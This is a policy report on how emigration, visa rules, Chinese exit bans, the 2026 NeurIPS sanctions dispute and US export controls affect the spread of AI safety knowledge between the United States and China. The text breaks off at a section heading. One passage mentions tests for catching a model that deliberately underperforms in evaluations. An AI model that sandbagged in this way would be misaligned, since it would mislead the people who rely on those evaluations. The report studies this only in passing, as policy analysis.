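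Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States brought new ideas, but they didn't make their American colleagues more productive. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union, about 30% of them for the United States, according to NBER's 2012 summary of the research. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared Americans whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose research overlapped little. Those with heavy overlap published less afterwards, wrote fewer outstanding papers, and were more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the Americans' lost output, but total mathematical output didn't grow much. In a later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran again found little evidence that existing scientists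 had gained.

This is a real harm of openness, but it is mostly evidence about competition for jobs and doesn't show that Soviet mathematics failed to spread. American universities had a limited number of mathematics posts and the best journals had limited space, so a brilliant newcomer could take a place that an American would otherwise have had. A government might reasonably restrict immigration to protect its existing researchers from this competition, but it would have little reason to do so if it wanted a safety technique to cross a border, because a second laboratory can adopt the technique without the first one giving it up.

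### American and Chinese scientists since 2016

Relations between American and Chinese science began to worsen around 2016. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, started investigating its grantees' foreign ties. The Justice Department then launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that brought 77 cases before it ended in 2022. Many of the cases alleged that researchers had failed to disclose Chinese positions or income, not that they had spied. Chinese scientists could still read American papers throughout this period, so studies of it are more relevant to AI researchers than studies of the First World War.

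*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examined how the NIH investigations affected American scientists, using over 113,000 scientists' publication records from 2015 to 2021. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) did the same for researchers in China up to 2021. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studied researchers and students in both countries up to 2019, and inferred from names who was ethnically Chinese.

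| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | American scientists who had worked with people in China | American scientists with other foreign collaborators | Impact measured by citations fell by 10%, according to ABC 17 News |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | Citations fell by 6%, papers in top journals by 9% and all papers by about 1% |
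| Flynn and colleagues | 5,983 researchers in China who relied on reading American work | 5,994 who relied on reading British work | No significant change in papers |
| Flynn and colleagues | 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States | 228,139 other researchers there | Papers fell by 8%, and the rate of giving up publishing was 10% higher |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese doctoral students worldwide | Other doctoral students | 15% less likely to enrol in the United States |

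The two results for researchers in China seem to conflict, possibly because the studies chose people with different links to America. Flynn and colleagues chose people who cited many American papers, while Aghion and colleagues chose people who wrote papers with Americans. The co-authors lost a working relationship, whereas the first group could still read American papers. That would fit the argument about tacit knowledge, but the studies' different dates could also explain the conflict. Flynn and colleagues' data end only a year after the China Initiative began and show a slight downward drift that might have become significant later.

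Aghion and colleagues have more direct evidence that particular people were hard to replace. The Chinese researchers found as many new co-authors as before, by turning to people outside the United States. But the average quality of their co-authors, measured by citations, fell and had not recovered by 2021. The loss of papers in top journals was also four times as large as the Americans' share of the authorship would imply. Losing an American who was one of four authors therefore meant losing about one whole paper, which suggests that many of the projects couldn't have gone ahead without their American members.

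The size of the loss depended on the American collaborators' role. In many sciences, the last author listed is the senior person who guides the work and provides the resources. Researchers in China who had depended on American last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American colleagues had mostly played supporting roles saw almost no drop. This comparison leaves out computer science, mathematics and physics, where authors are often listed alphabetically, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for AI. Across all subjects, the largest losses were among the most cited researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

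These estimates are best treated as approximate. The pandemic disrupted travel and redirected medical research during the same years, which is an especially serious problem for Jia and colleagues' study of medicine. In the Chinese study, the two groups often followed different trends before 2018 unless the analysis adjusted for field, seniority and earlier output. Aghion and colleagues also acknowledge that Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect with a similar design.

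Flynn and colleagues' result on citations calls for even more caution. In about 2.1 million papers by teams in China, the share of references to American work fell by 1.4 percentage points after 2016, relative to the share to British work. Among references to recent papers in the top 1% of their field, the relative fall was 3.2 points. American teams' citations of Chinese work did not change significantly. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Chinese scientists were keeping up less with the best new American research, even though it was available online.

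The 1.4-point gap could also have arisen without any loss of contact, because the American share started at about 21% of references and the British share at only about 4%. Suppose Chinese researchers had replaced 8% of each with references to China's own improving research. The American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3, which produces the same gap. However, the two shares moved in parallel before 2016, when Chinese science was already improving fast, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

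### Fear and formal rules

Flynn and colleagues argue that perceived hostility did more than formal rules to keep people away. The changes began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the new limits on student visas, and the rate at which American consulates refused Chinese students did not rise sharply that year. Output fell among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States who had no professional ties to China, and among those with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, many of whom had probably grown up in America. American teams as a whole cited Chinese work as much as before, but teams with ethnically Chinese members cited it less, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to a connection.

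Local politics seems to have mattered too, since the fall in enrolment was concentrated in Republican-leaning states. Applications from China to a university in one such state dropped sharply after 2016, while applications to a university in a Democratic-leaning state did not. That comparison covers only two universities, so it is more an illustration than a test. Surveys support the general picture. In one that Flynn and colleagues cite, 72% of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had considered leaving.

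The early start is also a problem for this explanation. Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had mostly applied the previous winter, and many papers published that year were written even earlier, so hostile campaign speeches can't have caused much of a change that soon. The later, larger effects are more convincing, but even those may have come partly from a shortage of Chinese doctoral students to work in the laboratories.

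A recent experiment avoids the problem of timing. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except for the location of a key collaborator. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal, and more likely to attach strict conditions, when the collaborator was in China rather than Germany. The reluctance was similar across scientific fields. People may judge an invented proposal more strictly or more generously than a real colleague's, but only the country differed between the proposals.

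A restriction may therefore discourage much more contact than it forbids. An exemption for safety research would help only if researchers trusted it, and those who fear an investigation may not want to be the first to rely on it. For the same reason, relaxing a rule probably won't restore contact immediately.

*How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (2025) examines China's decision to let some foreigners enter without a visa. It argues that visa applications take time and money and leave researchers unsure whether they can attend a conference or start a joint project. Visa-free entry is useful to study because it opens travel in only one direction. But governments usually offer it to friendly countries, and scientists in friendly countries may already be working together more.

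### Which side loses, and for how long

In the fields that the NIH investigations affected most, American and Chinese scientists both published less in 2019 and 2020 relative to the rest of the world, according to Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*. Scientists interviewed for the research described a reluctance to start or continue work with partners in China, and a loss of talented people and of access to laboratories and equipment.

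Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss per affected scientist was about the same in the two countries, but China had more affected scientists. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, and 99,000 American researchers were working with people in China. Aghion and colleagues calculate that without the lost collaborations China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000. This figure assumes that every lost collaboration did as much damage as those in their sample, so it may well be too high. China's output of such papers kept growing despite the losses.

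The evidence suggests that cutting contact modestly slows a rival's research as a whole, so a supporter of restriction could see a larger loss for China as a success if that were the government's only aim. But the losses spread across chemistry, energy research and pharmacology rather than falling specifically on dangerous work. In the United States, they fell mainly on scientists of Chinese descent, who had been contributing to American research.

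The United States lost students and graduates, with no obvious benefit to China. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese students who would have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not, with the steepest drop among graduates of top universities. More of these students went to other English-speaking countries, and the share who enrolled in China did not rise. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Studying in another English-speaking country hinders the spread of safety knowledge less than staying in China would, because a student in Toronto or London can still learn from experienced people.

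The effects last for years. Companies that had received wartime secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected technologies, and Gross could still detect this in 1960, 15 years after the orders ended. The harm to the Chinese researchers' citations was, if anything, still growing in 2021. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that technical collaboration between the two countries has fallen since its peak in 2019, although the United States remains China's largest research partner. Governments have continued to impose new restrictions, so this decline doesn't show how slowly contact would recover if they stopped. Translations caught up quickly after communism ended, but publishers can commission translations without first rebuilding relationships.

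### What this means for AI safety

None of these studies separates safety knowledge from other knowledge. They classify papers by subject, such as chemistry or computing, so a new way to test a model for dangerous abilities would count the same as a cheaper way to train one.

Recent studies of AI don't make the distinction either, but they do show that knowledge still passes between the United States and China. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds little evidence of a technological split. Chinese inventors still draw heavily on the latest American AI technology, and in some respects the connection is getting stronger. American inventors learn more selectively from China, and cite Chinese patents more outside the core of AI. Patents mostly protect things that companies hope to sell, so this is probably better evidence about capabilities than about safety. An inventor can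 also cite a patent after only reading it, so a citation doesn't show whether they had learned how to make the method work well.

Written AI knowledge also flows from China to America. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers built a large collection of open models while American controls tightened. Those models spread widely among programmers and scientists, including researchers at American companies. Personal collaboration has followed national alliances more closely. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) maps three decades of joint papers and citations and finds that Britain and Germany have become more integrated with American AI research but not with Chinese research. British and German researchers may therefore be a weaker indirect link between America and China than one would expect from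 their governments' greater freedom to talk to both.

The First World War estimates are a poor guide to AI because the war severely delayed journals from the other side, whereas an AI researcher in Beijing can read an American preprint and run its code on the day it appears. The studies in which papers circulated freely are more relevant, and most of their effects on output were losses of roughly 5% to 12%. Losses were larger among the best researchers and those who depended on a senior colleague abroad. If AI follows the same pattern, travel restrictions will do little to keep a published safety test out of China, but they could noticeably weaken the few groups trying to work at the frontier of safety research with American partners.

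Existing statistics don't show whether lost contact would harm capabilities research less than safety research. Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses in fields that Americans dominated, because Chinese researchers had fewer good alternatives. China has many engineers who know how to build advanced models, so a company that loses an American contact can usually find someone at home to ask. If China has far fewer people experienced in safety testing, lost contact should do more harm to safety research. But company secrecy about training methods may make capabilities research depend more on personal contact.

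A better study could use existing data to compare how soon Chinese researchers cited American and British AI papers before and after a restriction. It would separate safety papers from capabilities papers and exclude those that serve both purposes. If citations of American safety papers slowed by three months more than citations of British ones, and the gap for capabilities papers was only one month, that would be good evidence that the restriction had delayed safety knowledge more. However, a citation wouldn't prove that anyone had properly run the test a safety paper describes.

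## Exit permits, visas and conference rules for AI researchers

China restricts AI researchers' travel mainly by deciding which of its own citizens may leave, while the United States decides which foreigners may enter. A Chinese engineer who wants to spend a month at a laboratory in California therefore needs approval from both governments. Researchers presenting a paper must also follow the conference's rules about who may take part and in which city.

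The Chinese rules are harder to describe because most of them are unpublished. A published exit regulation, which took effect on 15 September 2026, allows officials to stop people who have broken technology trade rules from leaving the country. News reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, say that leading AI researchers must ask permission before going abroad even if they have broken no rule.

### Advice, passports and the Manus founders

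In March 2025 officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province reportedly warned leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, the officials feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, and that the Americans might detain someone to use as leverage in negotiations. The fear of detention had some basis, since Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* mentions a further worry, that foreign companies would recruit the visitors. At this stage the warning was not binding.

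DeepSeek, a company in Zhejiang, reportedly began collecting employees' passports around January 2025, when its R1 model surprised American developers. The stated reason was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. The evidence is thin. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates these events to 2026, a year too late, and describes the line between company policy and government guidance as blurred. It also cites Bloomberg in reporting that other private companies now hold passports, but the Bloomberg story mentions passports only in connection with state-owned companies and party officials. DeepSeek may well have held some passports, but there is little reason to think the practice is widespread.

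The best-documented exit ban in Chinese AI involved Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Manus started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it in 2025 for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, had three sources. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) adds that the two men could still travel within China. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters on 26 March that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin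 Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

The Chinese government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Earlier investors, including Tencent and Sequoia China, bought Manus back for $2 billion, and the company became independent again on 1 September with its founders in charge, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The exit ban presumably strengthened the officials' position, but it is impossible to tell how much, because they were also reviewing the deal.

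This dispute was about ownership of a company and had nothing to do with safety research. It could still discourage Chinese researchers abroad from visiting China, because the founders were living abroad and could not leave after they came back for a meeting. A Chinese safety researcher working in London or Singapore might now hesitate before giving a talk in Beijing.

### Permission to travel

By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had reportedly gone from advising some people in AI about foreign travel to requiring them to get approval before any trip abroad. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished in full by ThePrint, reports that the requirement applied to certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their travel plans, but had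 not necessarily needed approval.

China had restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and state company executives for years. Applying such limits to private companies was new, as was choosing people for their importance to the country instead of their rank or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people were on the list. The Next Web mentions several thousand researchers but gives no source for the figure. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

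On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission for even a short trip abroad, according to InternetUA's summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the change, and the government reportedly plans to lengthen the list of people affected. The requirement is probably meant to ensure that engineers who travel abroad return, since they are more likely to do so if their families are in China.

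Asia Times reports that authorities in parts of China tried out similar rules in the rare earth industry after many senior executives resigned from state-owned producers in 2025. Relatives of core staff had to apply well before travelling, and employees in key posts had to tell the Communist Party about their children's plans to study abroad. Former staff could not work for a similar foreign company for three years.

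The reports include no figures showing whether officials approve nearly every travel request or so few that people stop asking. Even if officials approved every request, having to ask would slow contact, because researchers couldn't accept last-minute invitations. It would probably hinder a visit to work out why a test is giving strange results more than attendance at a large conference, whose dates are fixed a year ahead.

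### The September regulation

The published regulation is State Council Order No. 841, which China's cabinet issued and which has 19 articles. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments can stop a citizen from leaving if the person has violated export control, technology trade or other regulations in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Officials don't have to show that harm has occurred.

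The regulation's other exit bans last between six months and three years, but the technology ban has no fixed limit (DLA Piper, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since technology bans are by definition about security, officials could probably use this exception often. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, says someone might learn of a ban only at the airport.

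But the regulation is narrower than the reported approval system. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that it creates no general requirement for permission to leave, and that officials can't use it to stop people solely because of their job or employer. They also distinguish a formal ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's own rules on travel approval and passports. An employer's rules may therefore prevent an AI engineer with a clean record from leaving even when the regulation doesn't.

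The government also had wider powers before September under the 2013 exit and entry law, which allowed State Council departments to stop people whose departure might harm national security. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese export control organisation, concludes that Article 4 now gives a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's founders.

Companies may be more careful than the regulation requires. Song and Guan advise them to limit what technical staff may discuss abroad, keep written records, and consider whether a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They list AI researchers among the people who need particular attention. A company lawyer who follows this advice might approve a prepared talk on model testing but refuse an afternoon of unscripted questions with foreign engineers, and the trip would then lose much of its value.

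Article 3 makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy and requires them to help officials check it. A traveller who makes false statements can lose permission to leave, so a workshop organiser who uses a vague title to avoid attention could get an invited speaker into trouble.

By 6 November Hamamoto had found no detailed rules on how officials should apply the technology ban, and no reported case of its use. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly China interprets its powers (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Any effect on AI researchers so far must therefore come from fear of the regulation or from the unpublished approvals.

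### Beijing's reasons

The government presents the regulation partly as protection for travellers. China Daily's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) quotes a police university professor who emphasises warnings about dangerous destinations and notes that people crossed China's borders 697 million times in 2025. In its official explanation, carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), the government says that some citizens leave under false pretences to run gambling or telephone fraud, and that others illegally transfer technology once abroad.

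The last concern has some evidence behind it, mostly from rare earths, which are metals that are difficult to purify. A Chinese columnist whom Asia Times quotes under a pen name argues that foreign companies got around export controls by hiring Chinese engineers to build identical factories elsewhere, and that American and Japanese projects relied on Chinese specialists to reach the necessary purity. A court jailed one manager, who had received about $510,000, for eleven and a half years for passing secrets to an employee of a foreign metals company.

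If the columnist is right that China's advantage in rare earths depends on tacit knowledge, keeping experienced people at home protects that advantage. The criminal case shows that China could already punish leaks, but the punishment came only after the secrets had got out, which an exit ban can prevent.

The argument applies less well to AI. Chinese companies give away many of their models, so a foreign competitor can get one without hiring an engineer. An engineer could still reveal unpublished training methods, such as how to get good results from limited chips, and a government that wanted to protect these methods would have a reason to vet the few people who know them. It would have much less reason to stop someone from traveling if their job is to test finished models for dangerous abilities.

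The approvals might also harm the industry they are meant to protect. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad early in their careers, before they become important enough to need permission. If they do, China will lose people who might have come back with foreign training.

### American visas

Hamamoto, comparing the two systems, notes that the United States has no equivalent ban on citizens leaving with technical knowledge. It relies on export licences to control the knowledge and on visas to control which foreigners come to learn it.

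Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, is the visa rule aimed most directly at Chinese researchers. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from student and exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. It doesn't apply to undergraduates, and it lasts until a president cancels it.

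The government has not published a full list of the organisations, so applicants can't always tell in advance whether the rule covers them. Under the rule, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by September 2020, and it refused nearly 2,000 applications in fiscal year 2021. These figures cover all subjects, and AI researchers were probably a small part of them. They exclude students who never applied because they expected a refusal.

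Proclamation 10043 covers visas for study and research exchanges, but not the ordinary business visas that people use to attend conferences. A doctoral student from one of the affected universities can therefore apply to present a paper in Atlanta, and a consular officer will decide whether to grant the visa. The same student can't spend a year in a laboratory there, though long stays pass on the most tacit knowledge.

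US student visa policy has been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department stopped booking new student visa interviews for about three weeks while it prepared to check the social media accounts of more applicants. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but in August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Arrivals on student visas that month were about 19% lower than a year earlier. The figure covers all nationalities and subjects, and the drop had several possible causes, so it is only a rough guide to what happened to AI researchers.

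Some nationalities face much stricter limits. A June 2025 US proclamation suspended nearly all new visas for Iranians, including those for students and conference visitors. Visa rules were an obstacle for them well before that. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter for its article *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time it takes to get an American visa.

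Researchers who want to work in the United States often need an H-1B, a visa for skilled employees. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they bring from abroad. Later guidance exempted most people already in the country on another visa, including foreign graduates of American universities. The order was due to expire after 12 months unless he extended it, so it may no longer apply to new recruits.

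A fee of that size is small compared with what leading AI companies pay their best researchers, but it could exceed the annual salary for a post at a university or charity. It would therefore deter small safety groups more than large developers. It might hinder safety work only modestly more than capabilities work, since large companies also employ many safety researchers. But the independent testers who are supposed to check those companies' findings would struggle to pay it.

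The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017. These measures can't be the only cause, because the drop started before most of them existed and China and other countries now offer good AI jobs.

Britain requires Chinese citizens and most other foreigners to get a government certificate before they start postgraduate research in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Like the American rule, this requirement affects long stays far more than conferences.

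### Five days in March

The foundation that runs NeurIPS is based in California and must follow American sanctions even when the conference meets in Australia. In a handbook for authors released on 23 March 2026, the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied paper submissions to sanctions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool so authors could check whether the rule affected them.

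Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and refuse to review them. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference. Some people outside China also objected. Jiang Nan, a University of Illinois professor who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined this time. On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused to review, although the rule didn't apply to her.

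The same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". In *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, Tang (2026) counted about 873 Chinese entities on the US Treasury's main sanctions list.

On 27 March, according to Reuters, CAST went further and stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS, promising to spend the money on Chinese conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese academics. It also stopped counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying results in its funding programmes. This could matter more than the travel money, because it gives even researchers who never planned to travel a reason to send their work elsewhere.

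NeurIPS apologised that day. It explained that the search tool covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers. NeurIPS says it never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

The mistake probably explains why reporters named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the excluded companies. The Treasury tool also searches a separate list of Chinese companies in which Americans may not invest, and that list includes both. The investment ban doesn't prohibit anyone from reviewing these companies' papers. NeurIPS replaced the link with one to a narrower list and now welcomes submissions from all "compliant" institutions and individuals, as it had in earlier years.

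The foundation must still refuse services to institutions under full sanctions. This probably affects few AI researchers, because Caixin Global reported that no Chinese universities were publicly on the list of these institutions, and many of the companies on it don't work on machine learning. The foundation could arguably do more for those who remain excluded. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, and engineering journals continued to review and copyedit work from Iran and Cuba. Roudi thinks NeurIPS should at least disclose whether it has asked for a waiver.

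The dispute changed almost nothing in law. Its practical effects depend on whether Chinese researchers came back after the apology. The 2026 conference has not yet opened, so there are no attendance figures, and a fall in Chinese attendance would be hard to attribute to the dispute because problems with exit approvals or visas could also cause one.

A few signs suggest that the break was incomplete. The conference website still lists a Peking University researcher as a tutorial chair and someone from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, as a chair of the evaluations and datasets track. Overall interest in the conference also held up. It received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102 (NeurIPS, 2026), though these figures don't show how many of the organisers were Chinese.

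### Choosing a city

Organisers can avoid one country's visa rules by meeting somewhere else. In 2025 the main NeurIPS meeting was in San Diego, and the organisers added a second site in Mexico City because of overcrowding and visa problems. In 2026 the main meeting is outside the United States, and the only American site is a satellite in Atlanta.

The acceptance rates imply that organisers proposed about 220 workshops for Sydney and about 110 each for Paris and Atlanta, so only a quarter of the proposals were for the American site. Visas may have influenced this, but most people would probably prefer Sydney anyway because it was the main site.

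Holding a conference in several cities helps researchers with visa problems only if they get a place in a city they can travel to. NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place for each accepted paper, at the site where it assigns the poster. If too many people want to attend one site, the organisers allocate the remaining places partly at random, but also consider necessity and preference. Someone who can't get an American visa presumably has a strong case for a place outside Atlanta. A paper's other authors must compete with the public for places, which makes it harder for a whole research team to attend.

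Moving a conference also doesn't remove the need for permission to leave China. A DeepSeek engineer who needs approval to travel to Atlanta also needs it for Sydney, and Chinese citizens need visas for Australia and France as well. The simplest solution for people on the approval list is to meet in China, as the Stanford nuclear workshops did, although Chinese participants then don't see how foreign institutions work.

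### Who is actually stopped

The rules affect different people, depending on their job, university and nationality. The table covers the groups most relevant to AI.

| Researcher | Leaving China | Entering the United States | Taking part in NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder or leading engineer at a Chinese AI company | Approval reportedly required for some | May apply for a conference visa | Allowed unless the company is under full sanctions |
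| Prominent professor at a Chinese university | May need approval under older practices | May apply, but Proclamation 10043 can block a research stay | Allowed |
| Chinese graduate student linked to a university on the military-civil fusion list | No AI travel rule reported | Can't get a study or research visa, may apply for a conference visa | Allowed |
| Other Chinese graduate student | No AI travel rule reported | May apply for any of these visas, with extra checks | Allowed |
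| Iranian researcher | Not applicable | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Allowed unless the institution is under sanctions |

Chinese exit controls mostly restrict senior people in companies. A senior engineer who has run dangerous-capability tests on a leading model has much of the tacit knowledge that foreign testers would like to learn, but may need permission to go and talk to them. Proclamation 10043 mostly restricts younger people in universities. A doctoral student can usually leave China but may be unable to get into the American laboratory where they would learn the most.

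None of the published rules exempts safety research. Article 4 applies to any citizen whose violation might endanger technological security, whatever their field. American officials could exempt a safety researcher from Proclamation 10043 in the national interest, but the applicant would have to persuade them. Academics have no general exemption either, and China restricted the travel of prominent academics long before that of company engineers.

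People who attend track-two dialogues probably get permission to travel more easily than the rules suggest. An official approving a trip can see that a dialogue has a respectable host, a fixed agenda and perhaps the government's quiet support. A visit to a foreign company's testing team is harder to justify and looks more like a recruitment interview. Case-by-case approval therefore seems likely to favour meetings about principles over meetings about methods. The State Department's limits on the Chinese nuclear exchange had a similar effect.

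Reporting on these restrictions has not identified a safety meeting that failed because of them or a safety researcher turned back at a border. The two people known to have been barred from leaving China were company founders in a dispute over a sale. This is a reason to doubt claims that exit bans have already cut off safety cooperation.

The lack of publicised refusals is weak evidence that nothing has been lost. Organisers who expect a refusal may not send an invitation, and a researcher who fears trouble may claim to be busy. Few people would publicise a refusal in a country where the foreign ministry had no information about a ban reported around the world. Organisers of safety workshops could provide better evidence by recording how many people they invite from each country, how many decline, and how many accept but then can't travel.

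AI capabilities can spread between countries without researchers travelling. In September Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of forwarding users' conversations with their own models to Claude. According to InternetUA, Anthropic counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, so such requests could pass on some of Claude's abilities. They might also pass on some of its safer habits, since the copied answers can include refusals, but they would not pass on Anthropic's skill in testing.

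## Export licences and security vetting inside AI companies

A foreign researcher with a visa and a job at an American AI company may still need a licence before seeing some of the company's work, because the deemed-export rule treats showing it to them as an export. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of particular AI models, apparently for the first time. It told Anthropic that foreigners, including those on the company's staff, could not use its two newest models without a licence.

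### When showing something counts as exporting it

The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents (green card holders). A Chinese engineer with a green card can therefore see whatever an American colleague can. In June a rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, could not use the company's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the order didn't cover him because he has a green card.

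For other foreigners, the need for a licence usually depends on their country and on whether the technology is on the Commerce Department's control list. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that until June nearly all the export law that applied to AI concerned chips. The Biden administration briefly added model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the list. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and chips, said the Biden administration had exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

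When a licence is required, the employer applies separately for each person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 proposal.

The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter is private and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. It can change the rules for one company without changing them for its competitors. The department has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional hearing in July that the letters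 don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

### A paper, a test and a model

If an American company publishes a paper on how to catch a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, along with the code, anyone in the world can read the paper and run the code, because both fall under the export control exclusion for published information. The fundamental research exclusion, which dates to the 1985 directive NSDD-189, also lets the company discuss the work with a Chinese employee before publication, provided it intends to publish the results.

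Suppose the company has a better version of the test and keeps it secret, perhaps because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. If an engineer demonstrates it to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the company has no exclusion to rely on, so the need for a licence depends on what the test contains. A test of whether a model lies about its reasoning probably involves nothing on the control list. But if the test checks whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent or write attack software, the model's answers may themselves be controlled information. Just Security warns that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it.

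The answers might count as military technical data, which falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). American policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always know in advance which rules an answer will fall under, so the proposal expects companies to exclude some employees from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, though not from using models in general.

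This part of the law restricts safety work more than capabilities work. The control list does not cover more efficient ways to train a language model, so a Chinese engineer without a green card could probably help design an American company's next model but not test whether it can help build a weapon. The restriction is understandable, since a tester who gets a working recipe from a model learns how to make the weapon. But it also prevents the engineer from learning how to run the tests, which is tacit knowledge that papers leave out.

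How export rules treat access to an unreleased model depends on the form of access. An employee who can copy the weights has the technology itself, and giving someone that access is probably a release in the legal sense, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. But because the export control list has no entry for weights, the company needs a licence only if the Commerce Department requires one by letter. An employee who only types questions and reads the answers never sees the weights. Under the government's position before June, typing questions would not have been an export, but some of the answers might have been.

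Internal models are a particular problem because they are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Companies in other industries keep records of who opened which files. Just Security recommends that AI companies record employees' prompts and the model's answers instead, because a model can produce controlled information that was not in any file.

### The June order

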